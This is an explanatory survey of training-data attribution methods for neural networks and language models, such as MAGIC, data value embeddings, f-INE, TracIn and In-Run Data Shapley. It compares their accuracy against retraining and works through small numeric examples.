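One reason may be that reusing the seed doesn't reproduce the run when 5,000 images are missing. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out that training is sensitive to small changes, while influence functions only predict a shift around the current solution. They conclude that such methods are often better at predicting how the population of models will change than how one model will. The experiment supports this for choosing data to prune, where the aim is a good model from any seed. It doesn't test whether averaged scores explain a particular model's mistake.

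### Effects on the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the change that an example makes to the distribution of the behaviour measure its distributional influence. Let X be the measure for a randomly chosen run with the example and Y the measure for a run without it. Three versions are:

- mean influence = mean of X − mean of Y, which is the averaged effect
- variance influence = variance of X − variance of Y (they subtract in the opposite order)
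- Wasserstein influence = W₂(X, Y), the distance between the two distributions

With equally many runs of each kind, W₂ is the square root of the mean squared difference between the two lists of results, after each is sorted and the values are paired in order. For the refund table, the sorted values are 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70 with the policy page, and 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50 without it. The differences are −0.10, −0.10, +0.05, 0 and +0.20, which gives a W₂ of 0.11. The mean influence is only 0.01, and the variance influence is 0.0296 − 0.0056 = 0.024. A company that worries about bad releases has reason to care about the added variance, since one run in five with the page has more than a 60 per cent chance of a wrong answer, and no run without it exceeds 50 per cent.

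Matching the two lists in sorted order gives the smallest possible root-mean-square difference between them. W₂ is therefore a lower limit on the typical size of the run-specific effects, however the runs are matched. In the table, that typical size is 0.25. A large Wasserstein influence proves that an example matters in individual runs, even if its averaged effect is near zero. The example may still matter when the influence is small, because it can raise the measure in some runs and lower it in others without changing the overall distribution.

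Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict these quantities without retraining on the reduced data. They train a set of models on all the data and estimate how each model's behaviour would shift if the example were absent. They use the shifted values as a sample from the distribution without the example, and give a mathematical argument for computing the shifts with influence functions.

In a one-dimensional regression, the example with the highest Wasserstein influence kept the retrained models in agreement. Ranking examples by their mean effect alone will underrate one like this.

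In the MNIST experiment, influence functions identified images whose removal made a small classifier's output vary less from seed to seed, which could make training more repeatable. For a latent diffusion model that generates images, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the Wasserstein, mean and single-seed rankings each put different training images at the top, but they didn't retrain the model to check which ranking was right.

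It is harder to establish how often the measures disagree. Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied small networks on the concrete and MNIST data. They trained 50 models on each of 20 random subsets that left out 10 per cent of the examples, then ranked the subsets by how much the distribution had changed. The footrule distance adds up how many places each subset moves between two rankings. Its maximum here is 200, and its average for two unrelated rankings is 133.

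| Rankings compared | Data | Footrule distance | Overlap in the top 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and Wasserstein | Concrete | 27.4 | 47% |
| Mean and Wasserstein | MNIST | 32.2 | 54% |
| Mean and variance | Concrete | 129.7 | 8% |
| Mean and variance | MNIST | 106.3 | 11% |

The mean and Wasserstein rankings are similar, so removing a random group of examples seems to change the distribution mostly by shifting its mean. The mean and variance rankings agree little better than chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 roughly normal values has a standard error of about 20 per cent, and removing a random tenth of the data may not change the variance by that much. The top 10 per cent also consists of only two subsets.

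Of the methods tested in the same experiments, including versions of influence functions, only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with the Wasserstein distance in the linear datamodeling score. Unlike the ordinary score, this version detects changes in spread and penalises predictions that are many times too large. It requires almost no extra computation if several models have already been trained on each subset.

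### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case against relying on the mean. Suppose that removing one example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but the better choice depends on how many models you can train. If you will retrain only once, you should probably remove the first example, because doing so is certain to help. Someone who can train ten models and keep the best should remove the second, because the chance of at least one large gain is 65 per cent.

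One proposal is to measure an example's influence by how easily one can tell from a model's behaviour whether the example was in its training data. This is a hypothesis test with two possible errors. One can conclude that the example was absent when it was present, with probability α, or that it was present when it was absent, with probability β. Making one error rarer makes the other more common, and the curve of the smallest possible β for each α describes how distinguishable models trained with the example are from models trained without it.

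Curves for two examples can cross, in which case neither example is more influential for every purpose. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of very many similar steps, each with a small influence, the combined curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that are μ apart. One number then describes the whole curve:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

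Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. If α is 5 per cent, a μ of 1 means that the test detects the example's absence 26 per cent of the time, and a μ of 3 means 91 per cent. The sign of μ gives the direction of the influence.

Estimating μ from the definition would take hundreds of retrainings with and without the example, so the f-INE algorithm uses a single training run and one auxiliary model. At many points during training, it measures how similar the gradient of the test question is to the gradients of two random batches, one with the suspect example added and one without it. It then subtracts the corresponding signal from the auxiliary model, which leaves two sets of values. Finally, it tries every threshold for separating the two sets and keeps the μ with the largest magnitude.

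This procedure measures something different from what the definition describes. The suspect example stays in the training data throughout, so the algorithm never uses a model trained without it. Its values vary because the batches and the stage of training change. A theorem links them to retraining, but it only gives an upper limit on the total influence. Panda and colleagues tested the scores by using them to find mislabelled and poisoned examples, which is useful but doesn't show that μ matches the results of retraining.

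In one test, they gave 20 per cent of a set of MNIST images the wrong label. f-INE found about 14 per cent more of the wrong labels than TRAK on average and about 4 per cent more than influence functions, but about as many as TracIn, an older method that adds up gradient similarities over the course of training. In another test, they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on instructions that included 50 biased examples about Joe Biden. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of these examples, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models.

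The f-INE paper also measured how consistent the scores were. For each training example in the language model experiments, it divided the standard deviation of the example's score across three seeds by the absolute value of its mean score. Averaged over all the examples, this ratio was 64 per cent lower for f-INE than for LESS. Three seeds are few, and the ratio becomes very large when a mean score is close to zero. LESS averages similarities that can be positive or negative, so many of its scores may well be near zero, whereas f-INE picks the μ with the largest magnitude, which keeps its scores away from zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the scale of the scores.

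Consistent scores are also desirable only for some purposes. On MNIST, Panda and colleagues swapped the order of two training images and found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK gave one of them a much higher score when it came earlier. They treat this as a defect, and it is one if the goal is to estimate the averaged effect. But if the image did matter more in the run where it came earlier, a method that estimates the run-specific effect should give it a different score in each run. Only retraining with and without the image under both orders could show whether the change in score was an error.

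## Following one example through one training run

Measuring run-specific effects by retraining takes a new run for every example. The alternative is to calculate how an example's effect passed through the rest of the original run. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara did this in 2019 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain optimiser that moves the weights against each batch's gradient, and called the result SGD-influence. It estimates the effect of skipping an example at one step, which Wang and colleagues call the trajectory-specific leave-one-out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*.

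They argue that large language models need this definition because a text's effect depends on what the model trained on before and after it. A classical influence function, which uses only the finished model, gives two identical copies of the policy page the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end.

### The unrolled formula

Suppose the policy page is in the batch at step t of a run with T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1. Let δ be the weights of the original run minus the weights of a run that skips the page at that step.

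1. At step t, the page moves the original run's weights by −η_t g, where η_t is the step size and g is the page's gradient. So δ starts as −η_t g.
2. At each later step k, both runs train on the same batch but from slightly different weights, so their gradients differ by about H_k δ. The matrix H_k is the curvature of the batch's loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After the step, δ has become (I − η_k H_k) δ, where I is the identity matrix.
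3. At the end of training, the behaviour measure m differs between the runs by about ∇mᵀδ, where ∇m is its gradient at the final weights.

Putting these together gives

run-specific effect ≈ −η_t ∇mᵀ (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) g

Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their version has no minus sign. If the page appears in several passes through the data, the contributions of all its occurrences are added up. The formula is a first-order approximation because steps 2 and 3 treat the gradient and the behaviour measure as changing linearly over the small distance δ.

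### A two-step case

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the effect of the later factors. Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and uses two examples, one per step. Example a has loss ½(θ − 2)², gradient θ − 2 and curvature 1. Example b has loss 7.5(θ − 1)², gradient 15(θ − 1) and curvature 15. The behaviour measure is θ itself.

If a comes first, it moves θ from 0 to 0.2. The gradient of b is then 15 × (0.2 − 1) = −12, which moves θ to 1.4. Without a, b moves θ from 0 to 1.5. If b comes first, it moves θ to 1.5, and a then adds 0.05.

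| Order | Final θ with a | Final θ without a | Effect of a | Effect of a by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1.40 | 1.50 | −0.10 | 0.20 × (1 − 0.1 × 15) = −0.10 |
| b, then a | 1.55 | 1.50 | +0.05 | 0.05, with no later steps |

The effect of a averaged over both orders is −0.025, which is not its effect in either run. Example a always pulls θ upwards, towards 2, but when it comes first, it ends up lowering θ because b's step overshoots. A step size of 0.1 times a curvature of 15 gives 1.5, so b's step subtracts 1.5 times the 0.20 that a had added, leaving −0.10. The formula is exact here because both losses are quadratic.

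In a model with many weights, the sign of an example's effect can change without overshooting. Suppose an example raises one weight, θ₁, by 1 and another, θ₂, by 3, and the behaviour measure depends only on θ₁. A later example has the loss ½(θ₁ + θ₂)². With a step size of 0.4, training on it lowers both weights by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 relative to the other run. The shift in the sum is still positive, at 0.8, but the shift in θ₁ has gone from +1 to −0.6. Later examples that correct something else can therefore reverse a training example's effect on one answer.

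### MAGIC and the REPLAY routine

For a model with a billion weights, each curvature matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. But the formula uses only the product of each matrix with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

The multiplication can start from either end. Working forwards from an example's gradient gives that example's effect on any behaviour measure, but every example needs its own pass. Working backwards from a behaviour measure gives the effects of all examples on that one measure. Working backwards is therefore the better choice for an engineer with one wrong refund answer and millions of training examples.

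This is how MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, works. It uses REPLAY, a routine from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, which tracks the optimiser's whole state as well as the model's weights. For Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the state includes running averages of the gradient and of its square. The routine is as follows:

1. Compute Δ, the gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to the final state.
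2. Go to the last training step and load the state just before it, along with its batch.
3. For each example in the batch, compute how a small change in its data weight would have altered the result of this step, and multiply that by Δ. This is the example's contribution at this step.
4. Update Δ so that it gives the sensitivity of the behaviour measure to the state before the step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier step back to the first, then add up each example's contributions.

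In the two-step case where a comes before b, Δ starts at 1. The last step moved θ by 1.2, so b's score is 1.2 × 1 = 1.2. Going back over that step changes Δ to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The first step moved θ by 0.2, so a's score is 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10. A single backward pass scores both examples, and retraining confirms both scores. For example, removing b leaves θ at 0.2 instead of 1.4.

Step 2 needs the state of the model before every training step, and saving all of them would take an enormous amount of storage. REPLAY keeps only about log T states at a time and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. This takes T + T log T training steps, and in practice handling one behaviour measure takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The reruns have to reproduce the original states, so the engineer also needs the order of the data, the optimiser settings and the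 random choices.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of retraining with the same random choices. On a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 when 1 per cent of the images were left out of training. The better of its two competitors reached 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on instructions and predicted its loss on exam questions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the competitors did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while the competitors' were off by orders of magnitude.

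The competitors were TRAK and EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that approximates the curvature at the final weights. Both come from work that aims to predict average behaviour over retrainings, and neither uses the order of the data, but the test measured effects in a single run. As the two-step case shows, even a perfect estimate of the average effect can have the wrong sign for a particular run. TRAK and EK-FAC could therefore score low here and still estimate averages well, but the comparison shows that an engineer should not treat their estimates as run-specific effects.

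MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data are removed. It was nearly perfect at 1 per cent but clearly worse at 20 per cent. The two-step case shows why. When a comes first, the scores are −0.10 for a and +1.2 for b, so MAGIC predicts that removing both would leave θ at 1.4 + 0.10 − 1.2 = 0.3. But θ would stay at 0, because a's score is negative only when b is present. Such interactions become more common when more examples are removed at once.

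In a later paper, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) give a second measurement. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and scored exact MAGIC on 500 test images. The mean LDS was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. They also fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on short stories, where the LDS was above 0.99 at both removal levels. Ilyas is an author of this paper too, so the replication is not fully independent.

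These are strong results for short or gentle training. The original ResNet-9 run lasted only 600 steps, and all the language models started from pretrained weights. Ilyas and Engstrom also added a small constant to Adam's update to keep its derivatives from becoming too large, in line with their requirement that training be smooth.

### Data value embeddings

MAGIC has to repeat its backward pass for every new question. Wang and colleagues instead compute, for each training example, the part of the formula that does not depend on the question:

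embedding of an example at step t = η_t (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) g

Once the embeddings exist, the engineer only has to multiply each of them by the gradient of the behaviour measure. The run-specific effect is minus the result. In exact form, each embedding would be as large as the model, so Wang and colleagues make three approximations:

- They replace the curvature of a batch with the sum of ggᵀ over its examples, where g is each example's gradient.
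- They compress the gradients with random projections, as TRAK does.
- They treat each layer of the network separately.

With the curvature replaced in this way, an example's embedding equals its own scaled gradient minus a correction for every later example. The correction is large when the two examples' gradients are similar. For instance, an early page on refunds loses influence if many similar pages follow, because the model would have learned the same thing from them anyway.

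The replacement works better for the losses of classifiers and language models than for other losses. It would fail badly in the two-step case, where b's squared gradient at θ = 0.2 is 144 but its curvature is only 15.

The computer saves compressed gradients during training and then makes one backward sweep over them. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1 per cent of the Pile text collection, the gradients took up 171 gigabytes on disk. The sweep processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for an efficient implementation of influence functions, which has to recompute every gradient on the finished model.

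Wang and colleagues checked the scores against actual retraining only on a small network trained on MNIST for three passes with SGD. The scores correlated strongly with the retraining results, whether they removed an example from only the last pass or from all three. Influence functions correlated weakly and gave the same scores in both cases.

By these scores, batches at the very start of Pythia-410M's training had a large influence on the final model, those in a long middle stretch had little, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. Nobody retrained the model to check individual scores, but an experiment on data selection supports the pattern. Choosing batches by how well their gradients matched those of validation data worked nearly as well when done only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 as when done throughout training, and it took less than a fifth of the computation.

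Early batches may matter mostly because they set the general course of training, rather than because the model retains their content. The passages that Speck and Shepard inserted early in training had left no detectable trace of their content by the end.

### SOURCE: a few segments in place of thousands of steps

SOURCE, Bae and colleagues' method for approximate unrolled differentiation, shortens the formula. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average curvature and gradients stay constant within each one. SOURCE can then replace the many factors (I − ηH) in a segment of K steps with one, exp(−ηK H̄), where H̄ is the segment's average curvature. For a single weight with a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.01, 500 exact steps shrink a shift to 0.0066 of its original size, and the approximation gives 0.0067.

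The engineer needs only a few checkpoints per run, but she has to estimate the curvature for each segment and compute the training examples' gradients at the saved checkpoints, which can be slow. When Lee and colleagues tried SOURCE on their language models, it reached a 24-hour limit before it finished preparing the first segment.

SOURCE also discards the order of examples within a segment. If both steps of the two-step case fall in the same segment, SOURCE estimates an upward effect for a in either order, because a's gradient always points towards 2. That is reasonable for Bae and colleagues, who want the averaged effect, but it makes SOURCE less suitable for explaining why a particular run went wrong.

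| Method | What has to be kept | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Data order, random choices and settings; about log T states at a time | Three to five trainings per question |
| Data value embedding | A compressed vector for every example at every step that used it | Saving gradients during training and one backward sweep; new questions are then cheap |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and a curvature estimate per segment | Curvature and training gradients for each segment |

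### Where the errors come from

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng and colleagues measured how far such scores are from the results of retraining. They separated the error into a mismatch between the formula and the real training procedure, approximations in the calculation, and small hardware rounding errors.

The largest mismatch was the optimiser, because Hara and colleagues' formula describes SGD, but most language models train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its past gradients and one of their size, and divides the first by the second to compute the update. Removing an example therefore changes the divisor as well as the gradient, and the running averages carry both changes into later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that tracks the weights and both averages together. It takes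 about three times as much computation and working memory as the original.

To test both versions, they removed single examples from single training steps, retrained, and computed the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects. These are some of the results for models trained with AdamW:

| Model and training data | Step size | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
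| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every setting, but the step size often mattered just as much. With larger steps, the two runs move further apart at each step, the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate, and the errors build up over the remaining steps. In the MNIST experiments, the AdamW formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, even at the largest of the three step sizes, but did worse for examples from earlier steps.

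The Llama figures are discouraging, because that run had only 64 steps. But the straight-line approximation does not account for all of the error. To save memory, Deng and colleagues used only random parts of the gradients and averaged the scores over ten selections. They also approximated the curvature in the same way as Wang and colleagues. MAGIC, which Deng and colleagues did not test, takes neither shortcut and differentiates the optimiser that actually trained the model, so its remaining error should come mostly from the straight-line approximation.

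They do offer a way to spot unreliable scores without retraining. It uses quantities already computed during the original run to estimate the likely size of the error in each example's predicted weight change. In small MNIST models, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error. An engineer could use it to decide which suspected examples to check by retraining.

### Whole runs and short windows

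The main question about MAGIC is whether it stays accurate over a full pretraining run. Lee and colleagues examined this in *MathaMAGICal* by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on half web text and half generated arithmetic. The arithmetic came as worked examples, single facts, verbal instructions and code. It included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test consisted of 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as (7 + 45) × 3.

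On a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps, almost 45 per cent of MAGIC's scores came out as infinite or undefined. This happened because the sensitivity Δ grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with every step backwards. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 32-bit floating-point numbers overflow at about 10³⁸.

Lee and colleagues then capped Δ during the backward pass, which made all the scores finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 retrained models per seed, neither value is distinguishable from zero, but a moderate correlation can't be ruled out either.

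I suspect that overflow is only part of the problem. The derivative can grow without limit as the run gets longer, but the effect of removing an example cannot. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, for instance, the difference between two runs eventually shrank again. Even an exact derivative may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of removing the example from a long run.

Over short stretches, the same method worked very well. Lee and colleagues restarted a 152-million-parameter model from four of its checkpoints and trained it for 100 more steps each time. They computed attribution scores for those 100 steps only and tested them by repeating each 100-step run without random 1 per cent portions of its data.

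| Checkpoint | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appeared | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| As it appeared | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| As it developed | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Once it was largely in place | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

A method that needs much less computation multiplies an example's gradient by that of the test question, both taken at the starting checkpoint. It scored 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows of this model and close to zero on the 86-million-parameter model. Its rankings did not predict what happened when Lee and colleagues removed the texts, even though the rankings looked convincing, with arithmetic among the most helpful texts and web pages among the most harmful.

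The usable window is short. On the smaller model, with 256 rows of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also seems to matter. With 512 rows per step, the LDS was between 0.97 and 0.99, but those windows were only 25 steps long, so the improvement could come from larger batches, fewer steps or both.

Smoothing the optimiser worked in a short window but not over long runs. Without the small constant that Ilyas and Engstrom add to Adam, the scores in a short window were not finite. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the LDS was 0.96. When Lee and colleagues raised the constant to 10⁻⁴ or more to stabilise whole runs, the model no longer learned arithmetic.

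These windows are also of limited use for debugging a finished model. Each was a new continuation from a checkpoint, on text that the original run had not yet reached and with a different batch size and step size. The scores therefore apply to the model at the end of that continuation, not to the finished 152-million-parameter model. An engineer could use the same method on 100 steps of the original run, but unless they were the last 100, she would learn only how the policy page affected the next checkpoint, not how much of that effect survived later training.

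### Many questions at once

Even when MAGIC is accurate, explaining a model's answers to 500 questions separately takes 500 backward passes, which is as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 trainings. Chen and colleagues try to reduce the number of passes by sketching, which means measuring a few combinations of the questions and estimating the rest. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several questions' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores.

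Fifty passes are too few to recover every list of scores exactly for 500 questions, so Chen and colleagues approximate each list by the closest mixture of the 50 measured combinations. Finding that mixture requires one extra forward pass through training for each backward one. They developed two methods for choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to keep the total error across all scores small, while SPELL gives every question equal weight so that questions with large scores do not dominate.

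| Method | LDS on ResNet-9 | LDS on the story model |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL, 50 passes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations, 50 passes | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL, 100 passes | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Exact MAGIC, 500 passes | 0.91 | above 0.99 |

These results are for 500 questions with 1 per cent of the data removed. SPELL is more accurate than random combinations when the number of passes is small, but it loses more than half of MAGIC's accuracy with 50 passes and nearly half with 100. A small total error can also be misleading. With 100 passes on ResNet-9, MAGE reduced the total error to 16 per cent of the size of the full table of scores, but its LDS was only 0.34 because a few questions with large scores account for most of that total.

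Sketching is therefore better suited to surveying a model's behaviour than to explaining a single mistake. Anyone with enough compute for a few training runs can use one exact pass for a single mistake. The same linearity helps an engineer who has 500 customer complaints about the same refund error and wants to know which training examples raised the error's average probability. She can use that average as her behaviour measure and get exact derivatives for all the training examples from a single pass.

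## Dividing one run's improvement among its examples

MAGIC and data value embeddings estimate how the finished model would differ if an example had been missing from the run. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang and colleagues instead divide the run's improvement among its examples. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, measures how much each update changed the loss on a chosen validation example, splits that change among the examples in the batch, and adds up each example's shares over the run.

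The validation loss can also be computed on an undesirable output. If the engineer uses the model's loss on the wrong refund answer, the credit goes to the examples that made that answer more likely.

### One update at a time

Let w_t be the weights just before step t, L the validation loss and g_z the gradient of training example z. For any part S of the batch, the fall in loss from an update that uses only S is

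u_t(S) = L(w_t) − L(w_t − η_t × sum of g_z over S)

Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in their formal definition, which would give helpful examples negative scores, but in their reported results negative scores mark harmful examples, as they do here. The weights, batch and dropout are those of the actual run, so nothing in u_t is random. An example's credit for the step is its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over all orders of the batch. Its score for the run is the sum of its credits over all steps, and the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the validation loss.

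Suppose examples a and b from the two-step case share one batch, and the validation loss is ½(θ − 2)². Training starts at θ = 0, where the loss is 2, and the step size is 0.1. An update on a alone lowers the loss by 0.38, on b alone by 1.875, and on both by 1.955. So a contributes 0.38 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes after b. Its credit is the average of these, 0.23, and b gets the remaining 1.725.

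A batch of 16 has 65,536 possible subsets, too many to try at every step. For small steps, a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

first-order credit of z at step t = η_t ∇L(w_t) · g_z

An example earns credit if its gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient. In the shared batch, this gives a 0.40 and b 3.00, which together exceed the entire loss of 2, because the step is too large for a straight-line approximation. The second-order formula corrects for this by subtracting

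(η_t² / 2) g_zᵀ H (sum of the gradients in the batch)

where H is the curvature of the validation loss. The correction is 0.17 for a and 1.275 for b, which leaves exactly 0.23 and 1.725. It grows when an example's gradient resembles those of the rest of the batch, so near-duplicates in the same batch have to share credit. Two copies of the policy page in different batches don't share it in this way. Each earns whatever its own step achieves.

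Real training uses steps small enough for both formulas to work well. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with the actual change in loss from updates on random parts of a batch. After they discarded outliers, the average relative error was below 10 per cent for the first-order formula and below 4 per cent for the second-order.

### TracIn and its checkpoints

The first-order formula is older than In-Run Data Shapley. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) started with a model that trains on one example at a time. They credited each example with the exact fall in test loss at its own steps and called this TracInIdeal. They saw no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the examples in a batch, so they used the gradient formula there and called it TracIn. In-Run Data Shapley supplies a rule for dividing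 the change, and to first order it gives the same scores as TracIn. Wang and colleagues call the gradient formula TracIN-Ideal, which is easily confused with TracInIdeal.

Most people who use TracIn compute TracInCP, a version that takes less compute and evaluates the formula for every example at a few saved checkpoints. It assumes the model trained on each example once between consecutive checkpoints. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn will almost certainly give two identical examples different scores, because the model has changed by the time it reaches the second one. TracInCP gives them the same score, which brings it closer to an average over data orders. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement in a sense, since the order would be different in another run, but an engineer who wants to explain one particular run loses information.

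TracInCP can score a text that was never in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues interpret such a score as the influence the text would have had if the model had trained on it at the checkpoints. The text's removal effect is zero, so a high TracInCP score isn't by itself evidence that removing an example would change the model.

According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found that scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full TracIn scores than scores from the last checkpoint did. By the end of training, the loss has flattened out and the gradients are small.

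### Scoring without storing every gradient

Computing a separate gradient for every training example would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a "ghost dot-product", which uses numbers that ordinary training already produces. In a typical layer, an example's gradient is a table that multiplies every input to the layer by every error signal at its output. The dot product of two such tables is

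(input of example 1 · input of example 2) × (error of example 1 · error of example 2)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes two dot products of 1,000 terms each instead of one with a million. Text requires the same calculation for every pair of positions in the two passages. The full procedure at each step is as follows:

1. Add the validation example to the training batch and run the usual backward pass.
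2. In each layer, compute the product above for the validation example and each training example, then add the results over all layers.
3. Update the model with the training examples' signals only, which the same backward pass has already produced.

On GPT-2, first-order scoring ran almost as fast as ordinary training. Second-order scoring needs another backward pass and took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

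However, the validation example must be available before training starts, and the engineer learns about the wrong refund answer only after the model is in use. Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints in such cases, which brings back the problems of TracInCP. The engineer could also repeat the original run with the same random choices and calculate the scores for the wrong answer during training, which takes about as much computing as one training run.

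### Extending the method to Adam

Both formulas assume plain SGD. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW but used these formulas as an approximation, so their scores did not strictly add up to the model's improvement.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derived a version for Adam. At each step, they treat the running averages from earlier steps as fixed and ask how the current example changes the update. To keep the ghost dot-product usable, they also treat Adam's divisor as a constant from the previous step. The formula then uses a simple product with the example's gradient again, but with a different scale for each weight. On GPT-2, training with this method processed 87.9 examples per second, compared with 92.4 without scoring, and used nearly the same amount of memory.

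The scores correlated at more than 0.99 with the actual effects of single Adam updates, while the SGD formula reached 0.84 within the same run. In the paper's abstract, the SGD formula's correlation is only 0.11, but that figure appears to come from comparing separate runs, one with each optimiser. In another test, Shapley values from repeated retraining with SGD had a correlation of 0.06 with those from repeated retraining with Adam. Ding and colleagues conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That is plausible, but they do not report a comparison between two sets of estimates from the same optimiser, which could also disagree because of noise.

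Scores that are accurate for each Adam update can still credit the wrong examples. Adam moves the weights using a running average of gradients, and with the usual setting, only about a tenth of an example's contribution through that average comes at its own step. The rest comes over the following steps, when the method no longer credits the example. The formula also adds the movement left over from earlier gradients to the score of every example in the current batch, so an example can receive credit for the effects of earlier ones.

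### The case for scoring a single run

In-run scores are specific to the model being studied, whereas Shapley values from repeated retraining are the same for every model produced by one algorithm. In-run scores also avoid the noise that random training adds to retraining-based estimates, but only in the sense that repeating the run exactly gives the same scores.

Wang and colleagues recommend retraining for questions about the learning process in general and for algorithms that do not learn through a series of updates, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which simply stores its examples. Retraining also needs no changes to the training code.

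The case for using Shapley values to pay data owners is that they satisfy a few fairness rules, such as giving the same value to two contributors who always add the same amount. In-Run Data Shapley applies these rules within each update, so the owners of two identical texts can receive different amounts if the model trained on one earlier. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, argue more broadly that the values depend on many practical decisions outside the learning task, which threatens the fairness that the method is supposed to provide.

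### Credit for a step and the effect of removal

In the original two-step case, a and b are in separate batches. If a comes first, its step moves θ from 0 to 0.2 and lowers the validation loss from 2 to 1.62, so its credit is 0.38, or 0.40 by the first-order formula. Then b moves θ to 1.4, and its credit is 1.44. The credits add up to 1.82, exactly the fall in loss from 2 to 0.18. But if the run had skipped a, b would have moved θ to 1.5 and the final loss would have been lower, at 0.125.

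| Order | Credit of a | Final loss with a | Final loss without a | Removal effect of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.38 | 0.180 | 0.125 | +0.055 |
| b, then a | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.125 | −0.024 |

In the first order, example a gets credit for helping, although the model would have been better without it. In the second, the credit and the removal effect agree except in sign, because no later step could change what example a did. The signs differ because a credit counts a fall in loss as positive.

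The first-order credit uses the validation gradient at the time of the step. When a comes first, this gradient is −2, so raising θ lowers the loss immediately. The removal effect depends instead on how raising θ at that step would change the final loss, which MAGIC computes in its backward pass. Here that quantity is +0.3, because a higher θ makes b's step smaller and leaves θ further from 2. Wang and colleagues estimate the removal effect in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, so the two papers' scores for the same run can differ without either being wrong.

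Wang and colleagues describe their summed measure as the loss change of a whole run on only part of the data. This is misleading because every step still starts from weights trained on the full data. For b alone, the sum gives an improvement of 1.44, but training on b alone gives 1.875.

A low score doesn't mean that removing an example would help, either. If the validation loss is ½θ² instead, a's step raises it from 0 to 0.02, which lowers a's score. But the final loss is 0.98 with a and 1.125 without it, so removing a would make the result worse.

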